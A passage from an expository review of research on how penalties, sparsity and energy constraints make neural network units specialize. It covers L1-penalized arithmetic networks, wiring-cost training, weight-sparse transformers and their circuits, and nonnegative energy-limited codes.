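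Shi and colleagues obtained the following results by estimating the effect of silencing each weight, which is faster than actually silencing it. The table gives the median M for the weights between the second and third hidden layers, the deepest of the three blocks of hidden-layer weights. The last column converts each final score into the number of rules a typical weight would contribute to if it contributed equally to each.

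| Penalty strength | M after 1,000 passes through the data | M after 5,000 passes | Equivalent number of rules per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not stated | 0.277 | 2.4 |
| 1 | not stated | 0.481 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.516 | 0.883 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.874 | 1.1 |

(These labels are five times the coefficients used in training, so a strength of 5 means λ = 1. The penalty uses the average size of the weights in each layer, not their sum, so the coefficients don't carry over to networks with an ordinary L1 penalty.)

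Specialization rises with the strength of the penalty and then levels off. A strength of 1 already has a clear effect. Raising the strength from 5 to 10 makes the network specialize sooner but not further, partly because a score of 0.88 is already close to the maximum of 1. Four strengths are too few to tell whether most of the rise between 1 and 5 is gradual or sudden.

This result may not conflict with the two-module experiment, where specialization stayed weak until almost all the links were gone. Penalty strength does not measure density, so the specialized networks here may also have been very sparse. At a strength of 1, the subnetwork for each rule was about as large as without a penalty, close to a quarter of all weights, which mostly reflects the selection rule. At a strength of 5, it was much smaller. In the most extreme network, the subnetwork for a(a + b) contained only 1.1% of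 the weights, or about 2,200.

### Why the effect is strongest near the output

The early layers changed much less. The first block of weights remained weakly specialized at every penalty strength, and the second reached intermediate values. The penalty averages within each layer. The first block has 4,200 weights and the next two have 90,000 each, so a single weight in the first block is penalized about 21 times as heavily. A weaker penalty on individual early weights therefore can't explain the smaller change.

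A more likely reason is the position of the weights. A unit in the last hidden layer can affect a rule only through its direct connections to that rule's seven outputs. If the penalty removes its connections to the other four rules' outputs, every weight leading into the unit affects only one rule. A weight in the first block affects the outputs along many paths, so it becomes specific to one rule only if the penalty cuts every path to the other four. Shi and colleagues did not divide the network internally, but they gave each rule its own outputs, so some of the specialization in the deepest block may follow directly from having fewer connections to those outputs.

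They propose another explanation, based on a result from statistics. In a linear model, an L1 penalty can pick out exactly the inputs that matter if these are few, have strong enough effects and are not too closely correlated with the irrelevant ones. Early layers may contain overlapping features that several rules need, while later layers may separate the features enough for the penalty to pick out the relevant ones. The proof applies to the linear model. Extending it to a neural network requires assuming that the trained network behaves almost linearly when its weights change slightly, and the proof doesn't show that training will reach such a solution. It also treats each rule separately, so it doesn't establish whether two rules will need different weights.

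The penalty's effect on the units' activity was less clear than its effect on the weights. Near-zero correlations between units increased most clearly in the first hidden layer, at a strength of 1. Under stronger penalties, more pairs of units in the deeper layers had intermediate correlations. Correlations should have fallen throughout the network if the penalty had simply divided the units into independent groups. The activity also varied along fewer directions, as the entropy of the variance across directions fell from 3.28 without a penalty to 2.28 at a strength of 15. With natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from an even spread over about 27 directions to one over about 10.

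### The form of the penalty and the checks on other networks

Shi and colleagues also compared L0.5, L1 and L2 penalties at a strength of 5. L0.5 and L1 produced small subnetworks that preserved their own rules, and the deeper layers specialized strongly. With L2, the subnetworks were much larger, worse at their own rules, and less specialized in the deeper layers. This agrees with the one-weight example, because L2 leaves many weak connections through which a weight can affect several rules.

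However, the comparison used the same coefficient, λ, for all three penalties, which does not make them equally strong. L1 pulls a weight of 0.01 toward zero with strength λ, while L2 pulls it with strength 0.02λ, which is fifty times weaker. A larger L2 coefficient might have produced more specialization. Some difference would probably remain, because L2 would still not produce exact zeros as L1 can, but a comparison at equal accuracy or over a range of L2 coefficients would be more convincing.

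Rule-specific subnetworks also appeared when the five rules were logical operations such as AND and OR, and when the network received images of digits instead of binary numbers. They also appeared in a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, although the size of the drop on other rules varied between tasks. The transformer had two blocks and represented each of its two input tokens with 32 numbers. Shi and colleagues analysed 23 runs and excluded seven that had used a different batch size. These tests show that the selection method finds rule-specific subnetworks in other settings. However, none of them varied the strength of the penalty, so the evidence that the penalty causes specialization comes from the original network and its arithmetic rules.

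In another test, they connected the subnetworks in new ways without retraining. One version fed the output of the addition subnetwork into the multiplication subnetwork to compute a(a + b). Another computed a² and ab in parallel and then added them. Both recovered much of the full network's accuracy on the composite rule. This is stronger evidence of separate functions than the importance scores, because each subnetwork had to work on inputs that came from another. The recombination also worked without a penalty, so the penalty wasn't needed to produce reusable subnetworks, but it made them much smaller.

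### The missing accuracy figures

Shi and colleagues measure each subnetwork's accuracy relative to that of the full network it came from, so a subnetwork can score 100% even if the penalty has made the full network inaccurate. They do not report how the full network's accuracy changed with the strength of the penalty, so their experiment doesn't show how much accuracy was lost as specialization increased.

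A few figures suggest that the penalty may have reduced accuracy considerably. Among the 120 networks used to recombine subnetworks, 30 at each of four penalty strengths, the least accurate on a(a + b) got 78.2% of bits right. If bit errors were independent, it would get all seven bits right only about 18% of the time. At strengths of 5 and 10, the recombined subnetworks matched or beat the full network on this rule, so the full network had not learned it perfectly. In a separate and much shorter training run, networks that learned all five rules together averaged 76.4%, compared with 86.8% for networks that each learned one rule. Both groups had the same penalty, so this difference measures the accuracy lost by learning the rules together under a penalty, not the accuracy lost to the penalty itself.

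A subnetwork can also have high M without failing at everything else. In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues made errors on one rule count five times as much as errors on the others. When they favoured ab or a(a + b), the subnetworks' relative accuracy on their own rules was 0.16 to 0.19 above their average on the other four. These differences are modest, even considering that guessing gets at least half of the bits right, which compresses them. Favouring either of these rules improved the full network on all five. Favouring a² or b² improved the favoured rule but harmed the others on average, and the subnetworks' accuracy on their own rules differed less from their accuracy on the rest. Greater specialization therefore did not accompany losses on other rules. Favouring a + b made the network worse at every rule on average, including a + b, so the effects of the weighting are hard to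 predict.

### Charging for the length of connections

A penalty can also depend on the length of a connection, as wiring costs in the brain do. After their work on competing experts, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) studied networks biased towards short connections. As Shi and colleagues note, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found that selecting for lower connection costs in simulated evolution can make networks more modular. Gradient training can respond differently to the same cost, because it adjusts every weight a little at a time, while evolution compares whole networks and keeps the better ones.

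*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) then tested whether such modularity was useful. Penalizing connections during evolution made the networks more modular and better at learning new skills without losing old ones. The modular networks had a separate module for learning, which kept reward signals apart from stored skills. Their advantage disappeared when the experimenters removed the ability to retain skills, which suggests that the advantage came from retention. The benefit also seemed to depend on neuromodulation, a mechanism that switches learning on or off for particular connections, so penalizing connections might not help a network without it.

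Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, brought a wiring cost into gradient training with a method called brain-inspired modular training. They gave each unit a position in space and charged for each connection according to its length d and the size of its weight:

Wiring cost = λ · Σ d|w|

This is an L1 penalty whose strength increases with distance. In the one-weight example with λ = 0.1, a connection whose best value is 0.25 keeps a weight of 0.05 at a distance of 2, because the pull towards zero is 0.2. At a distance of 3 the pull is 0.3, so the weight becomes zero. Units that exchange information therefore incur a smaller penalty if they are neighbours.

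Changing the weights does not move the units, however, and a unit may start out far from the ones it works with. Liu and colleagues therefore let units swap places during training. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, can shorten the wiring without changing what the network computes. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the method as a mixture of L1, locality and swapping. The L1 part could produce some specialization even without a penalty on length, so the length penalty may not explain all of it. The aim in *Seeing is Believing* was to make modules visible to the naked eye, and some of that visibility comes from placing related units next to each other. A network trained with L1 alone might divide the labour equally well, but with related units scattered across the diagram.

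*Growing Brains* (2023) applied the method to recurrent networks and compared it with a plain L1 penalty and with no penalty. The networks learned 20 cognitive tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. According to IAIFI, a physics and AI institute that supported the research, each task combines simpler subtasks from a common pool, so reusing parts of the network is useful. Units with similar functions ended up close together and connected to one another. The abstract states that the method balanced performance and sparsity better than either alternative. It also argues for having structural modules as well as functional ones, because a functional grouping may exist only for certain inputs, whereas a physical grouping remains in place for later tasks that need the same subtasks.

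Achterberg and colleagues also trained spatially embedded recurrent networks in 2023, and later work has used real brain geometry. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, networks with the positions of actual brain regions learned a cognitive task. They predicted brain activity measured by functional MRI, while networks without a spatial layout did not. This required the correct arrangement of the regions, not just a general tendency for neighbours to resemble each other. During training, the networks first came to reflect the brain's geometry and then partly departed from it as they learned the task, so short wiring and good performance evidently favoured somewhat different connections. These results show that the networks resemble a brain in some ways, but not whether they have modules that do separate jobs.

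### Few units, and connections that grow

Networks can also become modular without any penalty. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, trained recurrent networks of different sizes on up to 20 related cognitive tasks and calculated their modularity, Q, from the sizes of their weights. Modularity increased with the number of tasks in networks with 25 or 16 units, but had no apparent relationship to it in networks with 64 or 32 units. Wu and Gu suggest that modules allow a small network to reuse its limited circuits. These smaller networks also performed worse, so they became more modular in conditions where they had difficulty learning the tasks at all.

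In a second experiment, Wu and Gu started with 84 unconnected units and added 10 connections after every 500 batches of training examples until there were 800, about 11% of the possible number. Other networks had all 800 from the start. The growing networks became more modular than these, whether new connections appeared at random, favoured short distances or followed a mixture of the two rules. The final number of connections can't explain the difference, since it was the same in both kinds of network. But the growing networks had fewer connections for most of their training, so scarcity may still have mattered while they were learning the first tasks.

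*Task-structured modularity emerges in artificial networks and aligns with brain architecture* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops this research. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, it links modularity in multitask recurrent networks to the demands of the tasks, the capacity of the network and the way connections grow. It also reports that a pattern of connections learned by one network can help later learning even after the weights have been reset, particularly when capacity is limited. The wiring, as well as the values of the weights, can therefore contain useful information about the tasks. This kind of reuse differs from that of the recombined arithmetic subnetworks, which kept their trained weights.

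### Clusters that do not specialize

Most of these wiring studies measure structure more directly than function, and sparse networks can look modular simply because they are sparse. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports a control experiment in which networks were trained on random data, which contain no subtasks to separate. Pruning, the removal of weak weights, still made the networks more clusterable, meaning easier to divide into groups with few connections between them. But they were no more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights, so sparsity alone had produced the increase. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) therefore compares each trained network with copies whose weights have been shuffled within each layer. It also introduces a penalty that directly encourages clusterable wiring, which worked in simple fully connected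 networks with little loss of accuracy.

Golechha and colleagues (2025) studied a more targeted penalty, which discourages weights between groups of units chosen before training. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) report in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that this penalty produced separate clusters in the fully connected layers, but that the clusters did not reliably become more specialized in particular tasks than groups of units in ordinary networks. They also report that the penalty reduces accuracy. They use it as a baseline for their own method on a set of 100 image classes, so they have an incentive to find weaknesses in it, but the finding about specialization agrees with the two-module experiments.

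The difference from the arithmetic networks probably arises because the two penalties apply to different sets of connections. A penalty on connections between groups leaves those inside each group unpenalized, so a group that receives the whole image can still learn something about every class, like a module that receives both digits. An L1 penalty also applies to connections inside a group, so a unit that contributes a little to every subtask is penalized for each contribution. The arithmetic networks also had separate outputs for five known rules, whereas an image classifier has no comparable division into subtasks unless its classes happen to fall into natural groups.

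## Language models trained with most weights set to zero

With an L1 penalty, the number of surviving connections depends on how training balances the penalty against the task, but a designer can instead fix the number in advance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using transformers that predict Python code. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They wanted to make models that people can understand, so they measured the size of the part of the model that performs each task rather than specialization itself. But a unit with few connections has few opportunities to take part in unrelated computations, so these models are also a test of connection sparsity on a much larger scale than the arithmetic networks.

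### How the weights stay sparse

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every attention and feed-forward block reads from this list and adds to it. Each entry in the list is a channel. Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 channels.

After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the others to zero:

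W ← Top_k(W + ΔW)

Here ΔW is the optimizer's update and k is the number of weights the matrix may keep, set to the same fraction of the weights in every matrix. A weight that has become zero can become nonzero again, because the optimizer still calculates updates for it. If an update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight being kept, it replaces that weight. A separate rule usually leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons stop working altogether.

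Training starts with a dense network, and k falls steadily over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models). The learning rate includes a factor that rises as the number of nonzero weights falls, and that has doubled when a quarter of them remain. Without this adjustment, gradually reducing k brought no benefit. Gao and colleagues also tried using a smooth penalty to learn which weights to set to zero, but this gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

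The models also have mild activation sparsity. At each point inside the blocks, they keep the quarter of the values with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between prediction and circuit size, but too much made it worse. Greater weight sparsity also made activity in the residual stream sparser, even though nothing limited it directly, so connection sparsity and activation sparsity are hard to separate completely as causes of specialization.

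### How pruning finds a circuit

A circuit is the smallest set of nodes that still performs a task. A node here is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. To find the circuit for a task, they remove nodes by mean ablation, which freezes a node at its average activity over the training data:

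x → m·x + (1 − m)·x̄

The node's activity is x, its average is x̄, and m is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. The model's weights don't change during the search, which looks for the values of m that minimize

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. Since m can only be 0 or 1, it has no useful gradient, so the search borrows the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. The search is sensitive to its settings, and Gao and colleagues tuned them over 256 runs for each model and task. Even then some unnecessary nodes remained, so the reported sizes are upper limits on the smallest possible circuits.

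The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss (the average error in predicting the next token). When Gao and colleagues froze a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the sparse model intact, performance on the task collapsed. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary by this test.

The main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models to some extent. If ten nodes read from ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model might have only 15. A sparse model's circuit could therefore have far fewer edges without using fewer units.

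### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first feed-forward block read the token that opens the string. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other is a type classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head moves this information to the end of the string. It uses the detector's signal as its key, which determines how much attention a token receives, and the classifier's signal as its value, which determines what the head copies. The result raises the probability of the matching quotation mark.

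Suppose, using invented numbers, that the opening token has a matching score of 6 and 20 other tokens each have a score of 0. The opening token then receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double quote or −1 for a single quote, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95, respectively.

The last token's query, which the head compares with the keys, appeared to be constant. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query at one value across the whole training distribution, which raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

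A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal that marks opening brackets, then comparing the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10 tokens. If the unpruned sparse model works the same way, it should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, as did dense models of similar capability. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment also led the unpruned sparse model to close a flat list twice. These errors are better evidence for the explanation than the pruned circuit's accuracy, because they occurred in the unpruned model on inputs that the pruning had not used.

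Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, choosing them because they seemed simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The third, which tracks a variable's type, was only partly interpretable.

### Whether the full model uses the circuit

Pruning can produce a neat circuit that works differently from the full model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model for two pronoun tasks. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models did. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the advantage on the pronoun tasks was not just a result of counting edges.

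Drori then pruned a sparse model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have built a mechanism for it from parts that served other purposes.

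Circuits for real tasks also differed from the full model. One task required a pronoun for the first of two people, and the examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. A circuit could therefore get these examples right either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it could not have been relying on the opposite of the second person's gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs, which differed only in random starting point and data order, produced circuits that gave the correct pronoun almost no probability in these cases.

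An important difference in method is that Drori froze removed nodes at zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori acknowledges that mean ablation, which would have needed about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task, might have been more faithful. The results are evidence against the pruning method rather than sparse training itself, but they make the factor of 16 uncertain, because a stricter method might enlarge the circuits in sparse and dense models by different amounts. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits do not pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces the activity of supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from other inputs instead of an average.

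### Small circuits and specialized units

A small circuit that passes these tests shows that the model performs a task in a small part of itself, but other tasks may use the same part. If all 20 tasks used the same 12 nodes, their circuits would be equally small. Gao and colleagues infer from the circuits' small size that different tasks have disentangled circuits. A direct test of specialization would remove one task's circuit and measure performance on the other 19 tasks, as Li and Subramani did with their six tasks in dense models.

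The connections outside the circuits suggest that tasks still share some components. The string circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges connected to its four main components. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, but the simplified circuit uses only four edges. The other edges may have little effect, or they may serve other tasks. In more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found that concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

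A minimal circuit can also leave out redundant parts of the model. In the bracket model, a second attention block largely repeated a signal that an earlier block had written. Gao and colleagues removed the duplicate from their description and strengthened the original to compensate. This makes the algorithm easier to understand, but a complete account of where the model counts brackets would include both blocks.

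### Testing individual weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one nonzero feed-forward weight at a time and looked for the places in ordinary text where this changed the model's predictions most, instead of choosing tasks in advance. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules describing those places, each as a short Python function. For example, a rule might be true for the words "import" and "from" and false everywhere else.

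To test a rule, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the rule was true. The share of the damage that this repaired is the rule's recovery. They also restored the weight only where the rule was false, and the share repaired in this way is the inverse. The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule is true lowers the increase to 0.0001, and restoring it only elsewhere lowers the increase to 0.0009. Recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and was true at no more than half of all positions.

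The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score was reliably high over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
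| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which does not match the rates in the last column.)

The two story models are the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. About six times as many weights passed the strictest test in the sparse model as in the dense one. Some of this difference comes from measurement. A single weight in a dense model usually has a smaller effect, so random variation between texts can dominate its score. But small individual effects are also a real feature of dense models, in which many weights contribute to the same computation.

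Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models. Some may have a clear role that a short rule about neighbouring tokens cannot express, such as being active inside an open string. The rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

How specialized a neuron looks depends on the scale of the analysis. One neuron in the code model looks specialized for digits because it responds mainly to numbers, but it combines several narrower functions. Its nine nonzero input weights have different rules, including separate ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The test shows when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the computation.

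### More sparsity and more width

Gao and colleagues compare models by plotting pretraining loss against average circuit size. They call the best combinations of the two available at a given model size the capability-interpretability frontier. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero moves a model along this frontier, making its circuits smaller but its predictions worse.

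With the number of nonzero weights held constant, a wider model predicted better and had smaller circuits, so widening the model improves the tradeoff between prediction and circuit size. Doubling the width roughly doubles the number of units, so each has about half as many connections. Training can also place the same number of weights in more positions, which makes the wider model more flexible. An L1 penalty on a network of fixed size can't show this effect. Connection sparsity harmed prediction less when the network had plenty of units, which suggests that a shortage of connections and a shortage of units have opposite effects on specialization in these models.

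Gao and colleagues could not easily go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Training on more data improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger. A different measure of simplicity favored models with more nonzero weights, whose circuits generally worked better when the researchers forced every node to take one of only two values, although this result was noisy.

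### Why sparse models are slow

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, according to Gao and colleagues. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the advantage of sparse weights is certainty that units interact sparsely, and calls the drawback "terrible".

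Much of the slowdown comes from the hardware. The fastest circuits on a graphics processor multiply blocks of adjacent numbers. Keeping the largest weights wherever they occur scatters them irregularly (unstructured sparsity), so the processor has to load blocks that consist mostly of zeros. It can instead handle the nonzero weights individually, but only with slower, general-purpose circuits. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the fast ones. Handling weights individually would therefore have to skip at least 94% of the work to match the speed of the fast circuits. In practice, it was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

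Computation is easier to speed up when the zeros follow a regular pattern. Some chips can skip two zeros in every group of four adjacent weights, but this at most doubles the speed, and a much larger share of the weights in these models are zero. Training also takes extra computation because it starts with a dense network and the optimizer keeps calculating updates for every zero weight that might become nonzero again. Gao and colleagues don't expect special hardware to close the gap with dense networks, since connecting any weight to any arithmetic circuit takes up chip space that a dense design can use for calculation.

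### Scaling laws at equal compute

Moderate sparsity can improve prediction. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that describes how a model's loss depends on its size and training data. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) fitted the first scaling law for weight sparsity in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*. They found that, for a fixed number of nonzero weights, the best level of sparsity rises with the amount of training data.

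The comparison depends on how one counts computation. If N is the number of nonzero weights, D the number of training tokens and S the fraction of weights that are zero, the two common estimates are

Sparse cost = 6ND

Dense cost = 6ND / (1 − S)

The first assumes that every zero saves computation, and the second assumes that none does. They differ by a factor of 2 at S = 0.5 and by a factor of 100 at S = 0.99.

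Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, compared 500 training runs under both estimates of computation, using limited text that the models read up to 16 times. Under either estimate, moderate sparsity gave the lowest loss at large computing budgets. The lowest loss overall occurred at about 45 to 50% sparsity. According to the fitted law, a sparsity of about 60 to 75% matches the best dense model with the least computation. With 1.3 billion tokens of unique text, the law predicts that a model with 0.68 billion nonzero weights can match a dense one with 2.6 billion, using about an eighth of the computation. If that figure counts only nonzero weights, the saving falls to about a factor of three on hardware that can't skip zeros.

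This doesn't contradict the huge inefficiency that Gao and colleagues report, because their models are far sparser. A neuron that can read from 2,048 channels has about 1,000 inputs at 50% sparsity but only about 20 at 99%. For their main fit, Wu and colleagues trained models with up to 960 million nonzero weights, well beyond the range in which Gao and colleagues kept circuits interpretable. Wu and colleagues did not look for circuits, so their results show that removing half the connections can help performance, but not that it makes units specialize.

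Gradual pruning further complicates the comparison. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Journey Matters* that ordinary scaling laws also fit sparse training if N is the average number of weights over the training run. A sparse model therefore benefits from the weights it had early in training, and a fair comparison at equal compute has to include them. Their experiments went up to 80% sparsity, so it is uncertain whether the rule holds at 99%.

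### Sparse substitutes for existing models

Since training a very large sparse model is impractical, Gao and colleagues also tried linking a small sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate activity between the two models before each attention and feed-forward block. Part of the training objective requires each model's activity to predict the other's. Another part requires the output to match the dense model's when the first layers come from one model and the remaining layers from the other.

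In a test with a sparse and a dense model, each with four layers, Gao and colleagues found a channel in the sparse model that distinguished single from double quotation marks. When the text contained a double quote, they changed the channel's value as if the quote were single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. The sparse model can evidently help to locate how the dense model represents the type of quotation mark, but the experiment doesn't show that the dense model has a specialized unit, because the bridge may spread one sparse channel over many dense units.

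Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, applied weight sparsity to larger models without training new ones. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

The method creates intermediate units that each read from a few inputs and write to a few outputs. At equal accuracy before pruning, the resulting circuits had fewer active connections than those from competing methods. Exact factorizations with dense matrices did not give the same advantage, so it depended on sparse connections and not just on the division into units. The largest test used Qwen3.5-27B but replaced only one of its matrices. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, the method replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices after the nonzero values were further adjusted.

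The new units are not the model's original neurons, so a small circuit among them shows that the computation can be divided neatly, but not that training divided it among neurons. The original neurons may sometimes be adequate, however. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons in ordinary language models describe circuits as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to untangle a model's activity. Computation in dense models may therefore be more localized than their wiring suggests, even if their circuits are larger than those in weight-sparse models.

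## Energy costs and nonnegative activity

A designer can also leave every connection available and penalize the network for how strongly its units respond. Biological neurons are under a similar constraint because each spike uses energy, and their firing rates can't fall below zero. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) argue that these two constraints together push each neuron to represent a single variable, if the variables are independent. They wanted to explain why the brain contains cells with very narrow roles, such as grid cells, which track an animal's location, but the argument applies equally to artificial units.

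### The terms of the loss

The network minimizes four terms at once:

Loss = prediction error + β₁ Σ a² + β₂ Σ w² + β₃ Σ max(−a, 0)

Here a is the activity of a unit, w is a weight, and the β values set the strength of each penalty. The prediction error measures how well a readout recovers the right answer from the activity. The second term is the energy cost of activity. Without the third term, a network could divide every activity by 100 and multiply the readout weights by 100, which would reduce the energy cost by a factor of 10,000 without changing the answers. The last term penalizes negative activity and is unnecessary in networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative.

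None of these terms rewards specialization directly. It comes from the way nonnegativity and the activity cost interact.

### Why a mixed unit needs a larger offset

Suppose two units must represent two independent variables, x and y, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If each unit represents one variable, it needs an offset of 1 to stay nonnegative, so the activities are x + 1 and y + 1. The mean square of each variable is 1/3, so each unit's average energy use, measured as its mean squared activity, is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, and the pair's total is 8/3.

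The units could instead carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. This code contains the same information, and a readout can recover x and y from it with weights of the same total size. But x and y can both be −1, which brings the first unit's signal down to −√2, so that unit needs an offset of √2 to keep its activity nonnegative. The second unit needs the same offset because its signal also falls to −√2 when x is −1 and y is 1. Each unit now uses 1/3 + 2 in energy, and the pair uses 14/3, which is 75% more than when the units carry x and y separately.

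Without the nonnegativity requirement, neither code needs an offset, and both have an energy cost of 2/3. Without the energy penalty, offsets add no cost, and the two codes are again equally good. Both constraints are therefore needed to favor one code over the other. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, describe this in terms of symmetry. A squared energy cost fixes the scale of the activity but not its orientation, so a network can rotate its code freely without changing the energy cost, unless its activity must be nonnegative.

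Whittington and colleagues proved the general case for codes in which each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the variables plus an offset. If the variables have variance σ² and run from −r to r, and the units' activities have a total variance of C, the lowest possible energy for a given set of weights is

Energy = (1 + r²/σ²)·C + r² Σ |m||m′|

The last sum is over every pair of weights, m and m′, that one unit has for two different variables, counting each pair in both orders. It is zero only if no unit responds to more than one variable. In the example, the first part is 8/3 for both codes, and the sum adds 2 for the mixed code.

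Slight mixing also raises the energy penalty disproportionately. Rotating the separate code by only 5 degrees raises the penalty from 2.67 to about 3.01, or 13%. The increase is proportional to the size of the small weight, as in an L1 penalty, even though the energy penalty is quadratic. The pressure against mixing therefore doesn't fade as the mixing gets smaller, and it can eliminate mixing completely.

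### Removing one constraint at a time

In these examples the network receives x and y directly, but real inputs are usually mixed. To test this case, Whittington and colleagues generated six independent variables, mixed them with a random rotation, and trained a network on only the mixtures. The network had one hidden layer of 188 units and learned to produce six outputs, each of which depended on all six variables. To measure each unit's specialization, they calculated how much information it carried about each variable, then divided the largest amount by the total.

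With all the constraints, the hidden units divided into groups, one for each variable. Removing any one constraint produced units that mixed variables. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the variables when the inputs were a linear mixture. When each input was cubed, so that the network had to undo a nonlinear distortion, only the later layers separated the variables. Specialization was also strongest near the output in the network that learned five arithmetic rules.

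Penalizing the absolute size of activities or weights, which favours sparsity, did not separate the six variables. In the two-variable example, if activities can be negative, the total absolute activity averages 1 for the separate code and about 0.94 for the mixed one, so the activity penalty slightly favours mixing. The weight penalty probably failed because every input and output depends on all six variables. A unit that carries one variable needs connections to every input and output, while a unit that copies one scrambled input needs only one incoming connection. In the arithmetic network, by contrast, each rule had its own outputs, so cutting connections could isolate a rule.

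Sparse activity did produce specialization when exactly one of six categories was present at a time. Both the sparsity penalty and the combination of nonnegativity and energy costs gave the categories separate units. Whether sparse activity leads to specialization therefore depends on whether the things the network represents occur together.

### The limits of the proof

Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the original proof. In a corrected version, Whittington and colleagues restrict the result to linear codes and give a counterexample with four units. One unit fires in proportion to (x + y)/√2 when that value is positive, and a second fires in proportion to its magnitude when it is negative. The other two do the same for (x − y)/√2. Each unit is silent half the time, so none needs an offset. All four units respond to both variables, yet their combined energy cost is 2/3, compared with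 4/3 for the best linear code with readout weights of the same total size.

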